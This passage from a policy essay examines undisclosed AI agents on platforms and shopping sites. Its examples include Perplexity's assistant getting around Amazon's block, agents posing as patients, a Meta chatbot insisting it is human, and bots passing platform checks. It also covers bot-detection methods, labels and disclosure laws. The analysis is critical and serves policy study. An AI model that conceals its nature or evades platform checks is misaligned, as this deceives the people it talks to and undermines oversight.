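Covert promoters rely on that appearance of independence. MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By Stealth AI In Brand Citation Race* (July 2026) described brands competing to have AI systems cite them, which has led to hidden AI activity on Reddit, among other results. The peptide sellers who posted in a self-experimentation forum had the same goal. Reddit has deployed its own AI against manipulation, and MediaPost reports that it removes nearly two million fake votes a day.

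The usual rules of bargaining don't excuse these posts. A shopper on a seller's website knows she is dealing with a seller, but on Reddit she thinks she is hearing from other customers and doesn't know she is in a negotiation.

If a peptide seller uses an AI to post about its product, the label "posts for the company that sells this product" would protect readers better than the label "AI", although an honest account would carry both. With only the "AI" label, readers would know that the poster had not injected the peptide, but they might take the post for a neutral summary of other people's experience, and so might a chatbot that drew on it. With only the company label, readers would discount the praise whether a person or a program had written it.

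AI makes covert promotion worse by making it cheaper. A company that pays people to write reviews has to find them, instruct them and hope that they keep quiet. With agents, it can run hundreds of accounts, each with its own history. Commercial disclosure statutes already apply to some paid endorsements, but they were easier to enforce when a campaign left a record of the people it had paid.

### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

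The best-known dispute about an agent not identifying itself as software in a market is between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things for her. Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise this. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a "user-agent string", a line of text that would have let Amazon recognise the assistant and block it.

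Amazon put up a technical barrier in August 2025. Its complaint alleges that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to get around it, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. In October a lawyer for Amazon accused Perplexity of having "persistently refused to operate transparently" (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

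In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop, but an appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, paused the order about a week later and set it aside on August 4. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains the reasoning. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's own computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, so the court held that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon with the help of a tool. It said the answer might change for an agent with more independence or a direct connection, and it left open claims for breach of contract.

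The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. They wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, and on September 10 the court left its ruling in place.

*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon has since changed its approach, filing an amended complaint on September 21, 2026 that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The lawsuit is unresolved, and no court has decided whether a shopping agent must identify itself. Shortly before that filing, Amazon also blocked Muse, a new assistant from Meta, partly because it doesn't identify itself while browsing. Amazon says apps that buy from other businesses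 should "operate openly" and accept a refusal.

A comparison with ordinary shopping partly supports Perplexity. A woman who sends a friend to buy her groceries doesn't have to tell the shop, and the shop loses nothing by not knowing. Amazon already knows whose account it is charging, which is the most important fact about the operator. That makes this concealment much less harmful than posing as a customer on Reddit. But Amazon can't see that another company is receiving screenshots of its pages and choosing where to click. If the assistant buys the wrong item or leaks an address, Amazon needs to know about Perplexity to work out what happened.

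Perplexity's strongest argument is that an agent that identifies itself will be blocked. Amazon has its own reasons to block such agents, because it earns money from advertising and an assistant that ignores adverts threatens that income. However, this is an argument about whether a very large shop should be free to turn agents away, and secrecy is a poor way to settle it. A regulator or court could require agents to identify themselves and also forbid a dominant shop to refuse them without good cause, such as a real security problem. Without such a rule, a duty to disclose would in practice let Amazon choose which assistants its customers may use.

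This problem doesn't arise when a small forum turns away a labelled agent, because patients who want to talk to a drug maker's software can do so elsewhere.

### An openly labelled agent on the patients' forum

The drug maker might defend its disguised question about nausea by arguing that disclosure would make its research less efficient. Patients speak more frankly to someone they think is another patient, so the company learns why they stop taking the tablet, and future patients get a better one. The woman who halved her dose could also benefit if her answer led to clearer advice. But the company doesn't know how much it would lose by asking openly, because it hasn't tried. It also stands to profit from the answers, which makes it a poor judge of whether she has gained enough to justify misleading her.

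Suppose instead that the moderators agree to a labelled agent, and each of its posts carries the line "AI agent for the company that makes this tablet; we record your replies". Members ask it about side effects, and it answers from the trial results. If those answers are well argued, the label will probably not make them much less convincing, so the company would lose little by being honest about where they come from.

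The moderators shouldn't assume the label protects members from being steered. Most readers in Salvi and colleagues' experiment chose a book that a chatbot promoted, even when they saw a warning. A patient who is tired of feeling sick might be easier to influence and has more to lose. The moderators could therefore let the agent explain the trial results and pass on reports of side effects, but forbid it to recommend its own tablet over a competitor's or to urge anyone to stay on it.

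## Platform rules and how they are enforced

Moderators can hold an agent to conditions like these only if they know it is there. On a large platform, whether they know depends mostly on the platform's rules and the software that enforces them. Most large platforms require at least some automated accounts to identify themselves, but few require them to name their operator, and members rarely learn who is reading their posts.

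### What seven platforms require

Discord's rules for bots are in its developer policy, LinkedIn's are in its user agreement, and Wikipedia's are in a bot policy that its volunteers wrote. Each Mastodon server writes its own rules.

| Platform | Reading without posting | A person posting AI text | Who applies the label | Does the label name the operator? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | No label, but separate terms restrict automated collection | Allowed unless a community bans it | The developer or Reddit | No | Removal or restriction |
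| Facebook | No label, but separate terms ban unauthorised automated collection | No label for text, only for realistic AI video and audio | The person posting, with checks by Meta | No | Less reach, then limits on the whole profile or Page |
| X | No label, but developer rules ban scraping and profiling without consent | Allowed, though X is testing AI labels on posts | The account's manager | Yes | Less visibility or suspension |
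| Discord | The bot appears in the member list, and large bots need permission to read messages | Each server decides | Discord | No | Loss of access or of the account |
| Wikipedia | Free to read and copy | Mostly banned in English-language articles | The operator, once volunteers approve the bot | Yes, on the bot's own page | Block |
| LinkedIn | Unauthorised bots banned, including scrapers | Allowed | Nobody, because members may not run bots | Not applicable | Restriction or closure |
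| Mastodon | Each server decides | Each server decides | The account's manager | No | Suspension by the server |

Most of these platforms require a label only once an account posts. Other terms govern reading, and they do little to inform members. A company that copies posts without permission may lose its access, but nobody tells the people who wrote them. Discord comes closest to disclosing agents that only read, because an administrator has to add a bot to a server, and the bot then appears in the member list even if it never posts. An operator can avoid this by running an agent on an ordinary user's account, though Discord bans the practice.

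X has the strictest written rules. Its developer rules forbid apps to monitor users without consent or to infer their health, politics or religion, with a possible exception for aggregate research that stores no usernames. An automated account must carry a label, name its operator in its profile and link to an account that a person manages. It is not allowed to like posts. X's *Automation rules* (2026) require operators to get X's written approval before running a bot that writes AI replies, and allow bots to reply only to people who have asked to hear from them.

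In February 2026 X began enforcing part of this in its software. Its API, the interface programs normally use to post, now rejects an automated reply unless the author of the original post has mentioned or quoted the account (PiunikaWeb, 2026). This blocks a lot of low-effort spam, but not an agent that opens X in a web browser and types its reply as a person would. X forbids that too, but has to detect it first. The automated account label also depends on honesty, because the person who manages the account has to switch it on, according to X's *About automated account labels*.

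Wikipedia's rules fit the drug maker's case best because they apply whether or not it uses AI. Anyone paid to edit Wikipedia has to disclose their employer and client, so a human marketer, an AI agent and a marketer with an AI assistant would all have to name the company.

### Reddit's name tags

Reddit changed its approach in 2026, a change Social Media Today attributes to the backlash against the Zurich experiment. On March 25, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, published a post headed "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)" (PPC Land, 2026). Accounts that use automation in permitted ways now carry the label "[App]".

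Reddit's label has two versions, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Programs built with Reddit's own tools are marked "Developer Platform App". Other automated accounts are marked "App", whether their developers registered them or Reddit identified them. The labels have appeared on account profiles since March 31. Because they apply to the whole account, Reddit encourages people to use separate accounts for automation and their own posts. Huffman acknowledged that this creates a grey area. A volunteer moderator who uses a script for chores could be labelled as an app even though she types every comment herself.

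The "[App]" label shows what kind of account it is, but not who operates it. Reddit had already begun testing verified profiles for brands, publishers and creators in late 2025, which do show who is behind an account. A company's agent would need both the label and a verified profile to show members what it is and whom it works for, and neither would show what it does with their answers.

Reddit may ask an unregistered account that looks automated to confirm that there is a person behind it, for instance if it posts implausibly fast or a web agent seems to be operating it. If the account can't do so, Reddit may restrict it. Huffman said these checks would be rare and would not apply to most users. They began with passkeys and Face ID, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. Reddit also continues to remove about 100,000 bot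 and spam accounts a day. It plans to make reporting easier and to treat members' comments accusing an account of being a bot as evidence.

People may still post text that an AI wrote. Huffman called this "annoying" but said Reddit's concern for now was whether a real person was behind each account. In an interview quoted in Biometric Update's *Reddit CEO weighs biometrics, passkeys for proof of personhood*, he said the question was whether a human is using Reddit at that moment, "regardless of the tooling you're using". A marketing employee who pastes AI-written testimonials into her account would therefore pass the check, and the Zurich researchers would have passed it if they had posted each comment by hand.

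Reddit lets each community set its own rules on AI text. r/ChangeMyView can keep its ban on undisclosed AI, and a forum for people who write stories with chatbots can welcome AI text. This makes sense because communities differ on the issue, but it gives unpaid moderators a harder job than Reddit's. Reddit can look for technical signs of automation, while a moderator trying to tell whether a person used AI has little to go on except the text.

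### Labels on content at Facebook and X

Facebook mostly labels posts rather than accounts. Its owner, Meta, requires people to label realistic AI video and audio, such as a clip with a lifelike artificial voiceover, but not still images. *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Facebook introduced penalties for missing labels on December 2, 2026. When Meta detects unlabeled AI content that requires a label, Facebook stops recommending the post and notifies its creator, who can add the label or ask for a review. Creators who repeatedly leave labels off face limits on their whole profile or Page. A Page that regularly features an AI-generated person also loses reach unless it carries the tag "AI-generated Page".

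The penalty is well chosen, because people usually leave labels off to reach more viewers. But the rule doesn't cover written posts. An agent could ask about nausea in a Facebook group without an AI label, though Facebook might still remove the agent for using a fake account.

*X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes broader labels that X is testing. These automatic tags would show why X flagged a post and how its author used AI. Creators could dispute the tags, and X would use their responses to improve its detector. If this works, readers could distinguish a post that AI lightly edited from one it wrote. They still couldn't tell whether the experience in the post was real, because X would examine the text but not the author's medical history.

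### What AI developers forbid

Companies that make AI models also have rules about how customers use them. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids fake personas meant to convince people they are dealing with a human, fake reviews, and hidden sponsorship of messages meant to influence opinion. It also forbids planting material with a disguised origin so that search engines or AI systems will repeat it, which is what the peptide sellers on Reddit were trying to do.

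Anthropic also requires agents that deal directly with the public to disclose that they are AI, at least at the start of each chat or in the product's interface, though they needn't name the model. Like Walsh's red-flag rule, this requirement suits a shop's chat window better than a forum thread. The policy makes operators responsible for what their agents do through browsers and other tools, so a company is still responsible if its agent invents a false identity.

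OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit deceit, impersonation and spam, as well as profiling people from private or sensitive information without their authorisation. They do not expressly require disclosure that an agent is an AI. But a separate OpenAI guide from July 2025, *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025), rules out false testimonials and "concealing the role of AI technology in tasks or interactions".

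Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* also forbids customers from using agents to track individuals' online activity without notice or consent, or to build profiles based on sensitive characteristics. This ban would cover the drug maker's months of recording what each patient wrote. Both companies can agree to different terms with selected customers, including governments.

An AI developer can sometimes see prompts that a platform can't. Reddit receives only a cheerful post about a pill, but the developer of the model that wrote it may have the prompt telling the model to pose as a patient. Operators can lie in prompts, though, as the Zurich researchers did when they told a model that Reddit users had consented. Operators can also run a freely downloadable model on their own computers, where its developer can't see the prompt.

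### iLands and the server for humans only

An agent that discloses it is an AI may still be unwelcome. iLands lets people create agents that look for paid work to cover their own computing costs, and in September 2026 these agents began emailing journalists, lawyers and academics. In Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), the writer Ernie Smith describes receiving more than a dozen of these emails in three days, most of them offering to do his research for about $25. One agent introduced itself as Leo Ashford, "an AI agent running verified internet archaeology", and told him that his website repeated a myth.

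Smith knew the messages came from AI agents, but that didn't placate him. He is a freelancer, and the agents were offering to do the kind of work he does for a living. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who studies AI consciousness, told Koebler and a colleague that he had received about 40 messages in a week. Most mentioned his research and then asked for money in some form. One such polite email would have been easy to ignore, but each agent wrote as if it were the only one, and neither man had any way to refuse them all.

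iLands' founder, Kaixin Tang, apologised to Sebo. He said a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails", but accepted that this made them no less of a burden. iLands added a link for unsubscribing from one agent or all of them, and said it was working on limits to how often agents could write. Even if Tang is right that no person decided to send Sebo 40 emails, the company built a system in which agents had to earn money and could contact strangers, so it was responsible for limiting them before launch.

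Some people welcomed the agents. iLands reports that one called Pip wrote to the philosopher Henry Shevlin and got a paid commission. Another, Rob, writes songs and decided not to approach strangers. It has a public page, offers a free first verse and waits for customers. An agent that waits to be asked makes far fewer demands on other people than one that sends an unwanted email, even if the email discloses everything.

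iLands reported 77,508 active agents on October 23, of which 5,210 had posted, interacted or updated a profile on X. The second figure excludes agents that only read.

On August 30, about ten days before Sebo noticed the first emails, the researcher Michael Szell announced that datasci.social, a small Mastodon server for data scientists, had adopted the rule "Only human users". Szell (2026) explained that AI bots' attempts to sign up had risen by more than 1,000% in the preceding weeks. He didn't say who was behind them, and he didn't expect the rule to deter them. He wrote, "They won't care, but it's now explicit."

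An explicit rule against bots is still useful. A moderator who finds an agent can remove it without showing that it lied or sent spam, and an honest operator knows not to apply for an account. The rule also excludes harmless bots, such as one that announces new datasets, but Mastodon servers exchange posts, so members can follow those bots on other servers. An agent registered elsewhere can also reply to someone on datasci.social. If that becomes a nuisance, datasci.social can block the account or the whole server it comes from.

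Larger platforms are less free to refuse all agents because they earn money from some of them. Hutchinson (2026), in *X adds liveness check to counter bots*, notes that X has launched its own bot accounts based on its Grok model, which may have worsened its bot problem.

### How a platform finds an undeclared agent

A platform usually starts enforcing its rules by checking how accounts behave. Its software gives each account a score based on signs such as how fast it posts, how similar its posts are, where its connections come from and how many members have reported it. If the score passes a threshold, the platform hides the account, suspends it or asks for proof that a person is using it.

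Signs of automation are unreliable, partly because people sometimes behave like bots. In *On the Internet no-one knows you're not a bot*, Graham and Carlon (2026) found that people post repetitively on Reddit both by hand and with software. An AI agent can also vary its wording and delay its replies, as the Zurich researchers' software did.

Even an accurate detector will flag a lot of people if most accounts are human. Suppose that 3% of a million accounts are bots, about the share that Meta estimated for fake accounts in late 2024. A detector that catches 90% of the bots and wrongly flags only 1% of the humans would flag 27,000 bots and 9,700 people, so more than a quarter of the flagged accounts would belong to humans. A platform that suspended every flagged account would punish many innocent people, which is a good reason to ask for a further check first.

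**Self-declared labels** identify only agents whose operators are willing to declare them. They also help enforcement indirectly, because once honest operators have an easy way to register, a platform can treat an unlabelled bot as a violation without proving that it did harm. But operators lose something by declaring their agents, as the bargaining experiments showed for players labelled as AI. Facebook's penalty for missing labels offsets some of that loss, but only when Facebook notices that a label is missing.

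**Proof of personhood** is a check that a human is behind an account, ideally without revealing which human. The available methods prove different things:

- A passkey is a cryptographic key on someone's phone or computer, usually unlocked by a touch or a glance. Reddit's announcement, quoted in Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*, admits that it shows only that "a human probably did something". One person could use passkeys for fifty accounts.
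- X asks accounts that it suspects for a selfie video, Face ID or Touch ID, and plans to let people wave a hand at the camera instead. This shows that somebody was there during the check, if the video is genuine.
- World ID, which Huffman has praised, aims to show that each person has only one credential. A device called the Orb scans someone's irises and checks that they haven't enrolled before. The person's phone can then prove that they are on the list without revealing who they are. Each site receives a different code, so it can reject a second account from the same person but can't compare its users with another site's.
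- A government identity document is the strongest evidence of who someone is. Reddit regards it as the least private option and says it will use it only where the law requires it, as in the UK and Australia.

None of these methods shows who writes the posts afterwards. An employee of the drug maker can pass a camera check in the morning and let an agent use the account for the rest of the day. Requiring proof that each person has only one account would still limit the damage, because the company would need a different person for every fake patient. It could pay people for their credentials, but that would add expense, and those people could reveal the scheme.

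These checks are most valuable for votes. A forum could let anyone write under a pseudonym but count votes only from accounts that had shown they belonged to distinct people. Members who declined the check would lose very little, and forty upvotes would come from forty different people.

**Verifiable identifiers** let an honest agent prove where it comes from. The agent's provider creates a pair of cryptographic keys and publishes one of them. The agent signs each request to a website with the secret key, and the site checks the signature with the published key. Another program can't produce a valid signature without the secret key. ChatGPT's agent already signs its requests this way.

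A signature like this normally identifies the company that provides the agent, not the customer who gave it the task. A forum might learn that a request came from OpenAI's agent but not that a drug maker assigned the task. Members learn nothing unless the site turns the signature into a visible label. To be useful in a community, an identifier would have to lead to a responsible operator, as X's link to a human-run account is meant to do. An agent posing as a patient can also leave its requests unsigned.

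### Whether undeclared bots get through

*Social Media Bot Policies* reports on a 2024 test by Radivojevic and colleagues, the Notre Dame team behind the Mastodon experiment. They tried to put undeclared bots on Facebook, Instagram, Threads, LinkedIn, Mastodon, Reddit, TikTok and X. Each bot operated an ordinary web browser, used OpenAI's models to produce content, and tried to publish one harmless test post.

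The team succeeded on every platform. Meta's three platforms were the hardest, suspending accounts three times before the fourth attempt worked. TikTok slowed the bots down with puzzles meant for humans. Reddit, Mastodon and X posed little difficulty, although all of them had rules about bots.

The study is now mainly of historical interest, because X and Reddit have since added human checks and agents have become much better at using a browser. A single harmless post also doesn't show that a bot could have stayed active for months. The Zurich experiment is better evidence on that point. Reddit soon hid more than half of the experiment's accounts, but the rest kept posting. The iLands agents show how many accounts X now has to sort, but not how many broke its rules, since some may be labelled and approved.

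Platforms prefer to publish how many accounts they remove. In April 2026, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that X was suspending about 208 bot accounts a minute, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). That would be roughly 300,000 a day, three times Reddit's figure. Neither number shows what share of bots the platform removes. Removing 100,000 bots a day from Reddit would be a good result if 110,000 joined each day, but a poor one if a million did.

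A more informative test would resemble a discrimination audit. With a platform's agreement, outside researchers could register a known number of harmless bots, without telling its enforcement staff which accounts they were, and count how many were left after a month. The platform would also have to publish how many people it had wrongly challenged in that month, because it could catch every bot by suspending everyone.

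### Anonymous speakers and people wrongly flagged

The strongest reason to oppose checks that users are human is that many people need to speak without anyone learning who they are. A patient may not want her employer to know about an illness, and someone describing a violent partner may be hiding from him. They may not trust a platform's promise to keep face scans separate from posts, and they would suffer most if the two were linked. Several Reddit users said in response to Huffman's announcement that they would leave if Reddit ever made identity checks compulsory.

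Reddit says it wants to confirm that a person is behind an account without learning who that person is. It says it prefers to use outside verification services, set up so that Reddit never receives the user's real identity and the service never receives their username or activity. This is a good design, much better than keeping copies of passports. But members can't inspect it, and Reddit can't promise it everywhere because some governments require stronger checks. A patient in Britain may therefore get less privacy than a patient in Canada on the same forum.

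Enforcement mistakes are a more immediate problem. During an earlier wave of suspensions, X corrected an error and reinstated 99% of the affected accounts, according to PiunikaWeb. Some of the owners had spent days or weeks on appeals without learning what had gone wrong. One Reddit user wrote that Instagram had mistaken her for a bot and kept her account closed even after she sent videos of herself, and that she couldn't find a person to appeal to. By contrast, TechSpot's *Google expands SMS verification after developer gets wrongfully banned* (2026) describes how Google moved quickly to restore an AI developer's account after wrongly disabling it. It would be better if the speed of a response didn't depend on who owned the account.

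Members can also file dishonest reports. If enough reports trigger a check, people can use them to harass someone whose opinions they dislike. PPC Land points out that Huffman's post included no specific safeguard against this. Accusers risk nothing by reporting someone, who may then have to scan their face or stop posting.

These objections are good reasons to reject identity checks for everyone, but weaker reasons to reject all checks. Without any checks, the patient who is hiding her illness keeps her privacy but may be confiding in a drug maker's software. Platforms can reduce the harm from checks by never acting on reports alone and by offering at least one way to verify without a camera, since some people have no suitable phone or can't complete a face scan. A suspected account could stay visible and keep its old posts while a person reviews the appeal. More bots would survive under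 these rules, but that seems acceptable on a forum where people who lose their accounts also lose contact with others who understand their illness.

Operators are also partly to blame when platforms ask people to prove that they are human. Platforms do this largely because some operators run agents that pretend to be human, so an operator who hides an agent adds to the burden on members the agent never speaks to.

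### The patients' forum on different platforms

How much these rules would restrain the drug maker depends on where the patients talk. On X, its agent would break the rules even if it only read posts, because the company would be recording individual users' health. On Reddit, the company would need permission to collect posts in bulk, but members would see no label until the agent had an account. To post its question about nausea on X, the agent would need the written approval that X requires for any AI reply. The same question would need an "[App]" label on Reddit but no AI label in a Facebook group.

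An employee could avoid Reddit's label by posting the agent's questions herself. The invented recovery story would break Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules no matter who posted it, but the companies could enforce them only if they noticed. The automated upvotes would be easier to detect, and X bans automated likes without exception.

The patients in the example run their own forum, so its only rules are the ones they write. A short rule could require accounts run by software, and people posting for a company, to say who is behind them and to ask the moderators before collecting answers. It could also bar such accounts from voting. The moderators should decide in advance how to respond when someone accuses a member of being a bot. They could talk to the member privately and check how long she has been on the forum, but they shouldn't ask her for a passport or medical records to prove that she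 is a patient.

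## Disclosure laws compared

Governments can fine operators that break their disclosure rules, whereas forums can only remove them. By December 2026 the European Union, China and several American states had laws that required at least some AI systems to identify themselves. The laws differ on when the duty begins and who bears it, and most require only that the agent disclose that it is an AI.

### Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act

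The AI Act is an EU regulation from 2024 that sets rules for AI systems according to the risks they pose. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(1) has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. Most of the detail comes from the European Commission's guidelines, which are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

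The European Commission approved the content of the guidelines on July 20, but its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) states that they would apply only after formal adoption in every official language. The EU's Official Journal published the final text on November 12 as C/2026/6005, according to InfoEUROPA's *Transparencia sistemas de IA en Europa* (2026). The details below come from the wording approved in July.

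The European Commission breaks the article into four elements, and a system has to meet all of them:

- It is an AI system, which rules out scripts that send fixed replies.
- It is intended to interact. People can give it input and get a response that fits, or it can act first and draw a response from them. One question and one reply are enough.
- The interaction is direct, meaning that the system's output reaches people without a human passing it on.
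- The other party is a human being, including an employee who deals with the agent for her company. Software that exchanges data only with other software is outside the rule.

The second element excludes systems that collect data passively and can't hold an exchange, such as a door that opens when a camera recognises a face. If an agent can post in a forum but only reads it, its provider must already have built in the disclosure, but notice isn't required until the agent first interacts with someone. Forum members therefore don't have to be told about either kind of system while it is only reading.

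A provider often can't predict whom its agent will meet, so under the Commission's guidelines it should build disclosure into the agent's architecture and instruct the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to encounter a person. Under the guidelines, agents must also disclose on whose behalf they act, but this requirement has a weaker legal basis because Article 50(1) requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. A provider fined only for omitting its customer's name could argue that the Commission had created a duty that isn't in the legislation.

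### What counts as telling people

Providers can choose how to disclose, but the European Commission says it isn't enough to include a sentence in the terms and conditions, call the agent an "assistant", or post a general notice that a website's services use AI. One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough. Providers will probably need to add reminders in riskier settings, such as health advice or conversations with people in distress.

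The notice is due at each person's first interaction, so someone who joins a thread in its third week must also receive one. People who read the thread without replying are less protected, because Article 50(1) covers those who interact directly. A label on every post would inform both groups.

An agent must also disclose its nature when someone asks, or when the conversation suggests that someone is confused about it. The second trigger is unusual, and it is valuable because a patient who suspects nothing may still write something like "it's good to hear from another patient", which the agent then has to correct.

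Providers can omit the notice if the AI's nature is obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", a standard from EU consumer law. The provider must work out who is likely to encounter the system, including people outside its intended audience, and what an average member of that group would notice. The exception applies only if there is "almost no doubt left". A coding assistant sold only to professional developers qualifies, as does a computer-controlled character in a single-player game. General awareness of bots isn't enough, so an operator can't argue that everyone expects them on social media. The exception is also unavailable if the audience may include children, elderly people or people with disabilities to whom the AI's nature would be less obvious, so an AI on a patients' forum is very unlikely to qualify.

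### Research, police work and human review

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The European Commission gives the example of a study testing whether people can tell a speaking AI from a human. The researchers don't have to make the AI identify itself. A team that repeated the Zurich experiment in the EU today could probably rely on this exclusion if it had built its system only for the study. Research ethics and data protection law would still apply, so the team would have to justify guessing people's ethnicity and politics.

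The research exclusion helps companies less, because the duty to disclose applies if a system serves any purpose besides research. The Act separately excludes testing before a product's launch, but not testing in real-world conditions. A company that tests an agent on a public forum must therefore still disclose it.

A further exception covers systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crimes, such as the "AI-undercover agent" mentioned in the guidelines. The authorising law must specify the purposes and circumstances of use and protect third parties, but it needn't mention the particular system, or even AI. Public bodies other than the police can qualify. The medicines regulator that suspects the drug maker of inventing a patient could rely on the exception only if it had legal power to investigate crimes and inventing the patient might be a crime.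 A chatbot through which the public reports crimes must still identify itself as AI. Rules on what evidence prosecutors must disclose also still apply.

Under the guidelines, the test for messages that humans have reviewed is who is really conducting the conversation. A customer service worker who uses AI to phrase her replies is conducting it herself. The Zurich researchers probably weren't, because they checked comments mainly for harm and didn't take part in the discussions as themselves, though the guidelines don't specify how careful a review has to be.

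### Why the duty falls on providers

Article 50(1) places its duty on the provider, not on the deployer who decides what the agent does. This works well for a chatbot that thousands of shops use, because one company can build in the disclosure for all of them, but less well when the deployer wants to hide that the agent is an AI. Suppose the drug maker buys an agent that introduces itself as an AI, then instructs it to pose as a patient. The provider has to ensure that people are informed throughout the system's life, whoever uses it, so it should make the disclosure hard to switch off. But the guidelines don't clearly make the drug maker liable under Article 50(1) for switching it off. A company becomes a provider itself if it modifies a system, for example with new training data, and runs it under its own name, but a few lines of instructions may not count as a modification.

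The AI Act's exemption for personal, non-professional use applies only to deployers, so it may not excuse a hobbyist who builds an agent and puts it into use. The disclosure rule also covers open-source systems. Providers outside the EU are covered if people in the EU use their system's output, except where that use is incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A drug maker with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €300 million, although the authorities have to consider how serious the breach was and whether it was intentional. Anyone may complain to the national authority, but they would first have to suspect that the account is run by an AI.

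### California's SB 1001

The California Legislature's *Bots* (2018), better known as SB 1001, has been in force since July 2019. It covers much less than the EU's rule. To establish a breach, someone would have to prove all of the following:

- The account was a bot, meaning an automated account for which a person did not produce substantially all of the posts or actions.
- It communicated or interacted online with someone in California.
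- Its operator intended to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity.
- The operator did so to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication.
- The aim was to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

An operator that clearly and conspicuously discloses that the account is a bot is not liable.

SB 1001 requires deception about content, so it might not have applied to the undisclosed chatbot in the 2019 loan experiment if everything the chatbot said about the loans was accurate. The last requirement, a connection to a sale or an election, excludes even more. A flood of false responses like the one in the UK's vaping consultation would be lawful under SB 1001 because a consultation is neither. The Zurich researchers' accounts would also be lawful, since they sold nothing.

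Senator Robert Hertzberg, the bill's author, originally proposed a broader law. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Bots* (2018), the March 2018 version would have covered anyone who used an undisclosed bot intending to mislead people on any subject. It would also have required platforms to accept reports of such bots, respond quickly and send regular figures to the state's Attorney General. The final law expressly puts no duty on platforms' service providers. It sets no penalty of its own, so enforcement depends on other laws, such as California's general ban on unfair business practices.

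### AB 410, which nearly replaced it

In February 2025 Assembly Member Lori Wilson introduced AB 410, which would have removed the need to prove an intent to deceive or a connection to a sale or election. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Bots* (2025), anyone using a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to ensure that it disclosed that it was a bot when it first communicated with a person, answered truthfully if asked about its identity, and did not mislead people about it.

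The duties to answer truthfully and not to mislead matter because a bot can contradict its own label. The committee cites WIRED magazine's tests of Max, a Meta chatbot modelled on a celebrity chef. A label beneath Max's picture identified it as AI, but when WIRED asked whether it was an AI, it replied, "I'm the real deal, baby!" It kept claiming to be real however often WIRED asked. The label would probably have protected Meta under SB 1001, but the answer would still have violated AB 410.

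AB 410 applied only to accounts whose posts were almost entirely produced by generative AI and that a reasonable person could mistake for human. Its author also agreed to exempt bots under some human oversight. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared this exemption to an earlier California law on messages to patients, which doesn't require an AI disclaimer if a licensed professional has read the message. The comparison is generous, because a doctor who reads a message is qualified to judge it and can lose her licence, while AB 410 didn't specify who had to oversee a bot or how closely.

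The bill would have let public prosecutors seek a court order and $1,000 for each violation, but it didn't define what counted as one violation. An agent that used one account to mislead 500 members of a forum could have cost its operator $500,000 if a court counted each person misled, or $1,000 if it counted each account used.

AB 410 had little visible opposition by the time it reached the Senate. Microsoft supported it, and the Senate committee had received no objections in time for its hearing. LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) shows that the Assembly passed the bill 77 to 2 on June 3, 2025, and that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 13 to 0 on July 15. The Senate Appropriations Committee placed it on its suspense file, a list of bills that would cost the state money, and held it there on August 29. No vote is recorded for that decision.

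AB 410 could have returned the following year, but LegiScan lists no later action. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026) reports that the two-year session ended on August 31, 2026, and the bill appears to have lapsed with it. Legislators passed other chatbot measures before then.

Even AB 410 would have required bots to disclose only their nature. An older California rule on telephone calls requires much more. Before an automatic dialling device plays its message, a natural voice must give the business's name, address and telephone number, state the nature of the call, say whether the message uses an artificial voice, and ask whether the person is willing to hear it. The call therefore discloses its nature, its operator and something of its purpose, and the listener can refuse the message. This shows that disclosing all three is practical,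 at least where the law applies to one device with one use.

### The free speech objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts laws that make people speak as well as laws that silence them. The legal scholars Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo applied this to bots in *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019). They argued that people use bots to express themselves, sometimes in art or satire that depends on the audience being unsure whether it is dealing with a bot. Requiring every bot to disclose that it is a bot would burden this speech as well as fraud.

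Lamo and Calo also worried about anonymity. If the authorities suspect an anonymous account is an undeclared bot, the person behind it may have to identify herself to prove it isn't, and an official who dislikes what she writes could use the law to unmask her. They thought narrower rules, aimed at particular harms in particular settings, were more likely to survive in court. SB 1001 is roughly a rule of that kind.

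The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, objected to AB 410 on similar grounds. It argued that a disclosure rule covering all chatbots, rather than just malicious or deceptive ones, would serve no significant interest and would violate the First Amendment. It pointed out that humans write the code for even the most sophisticated chatbots.

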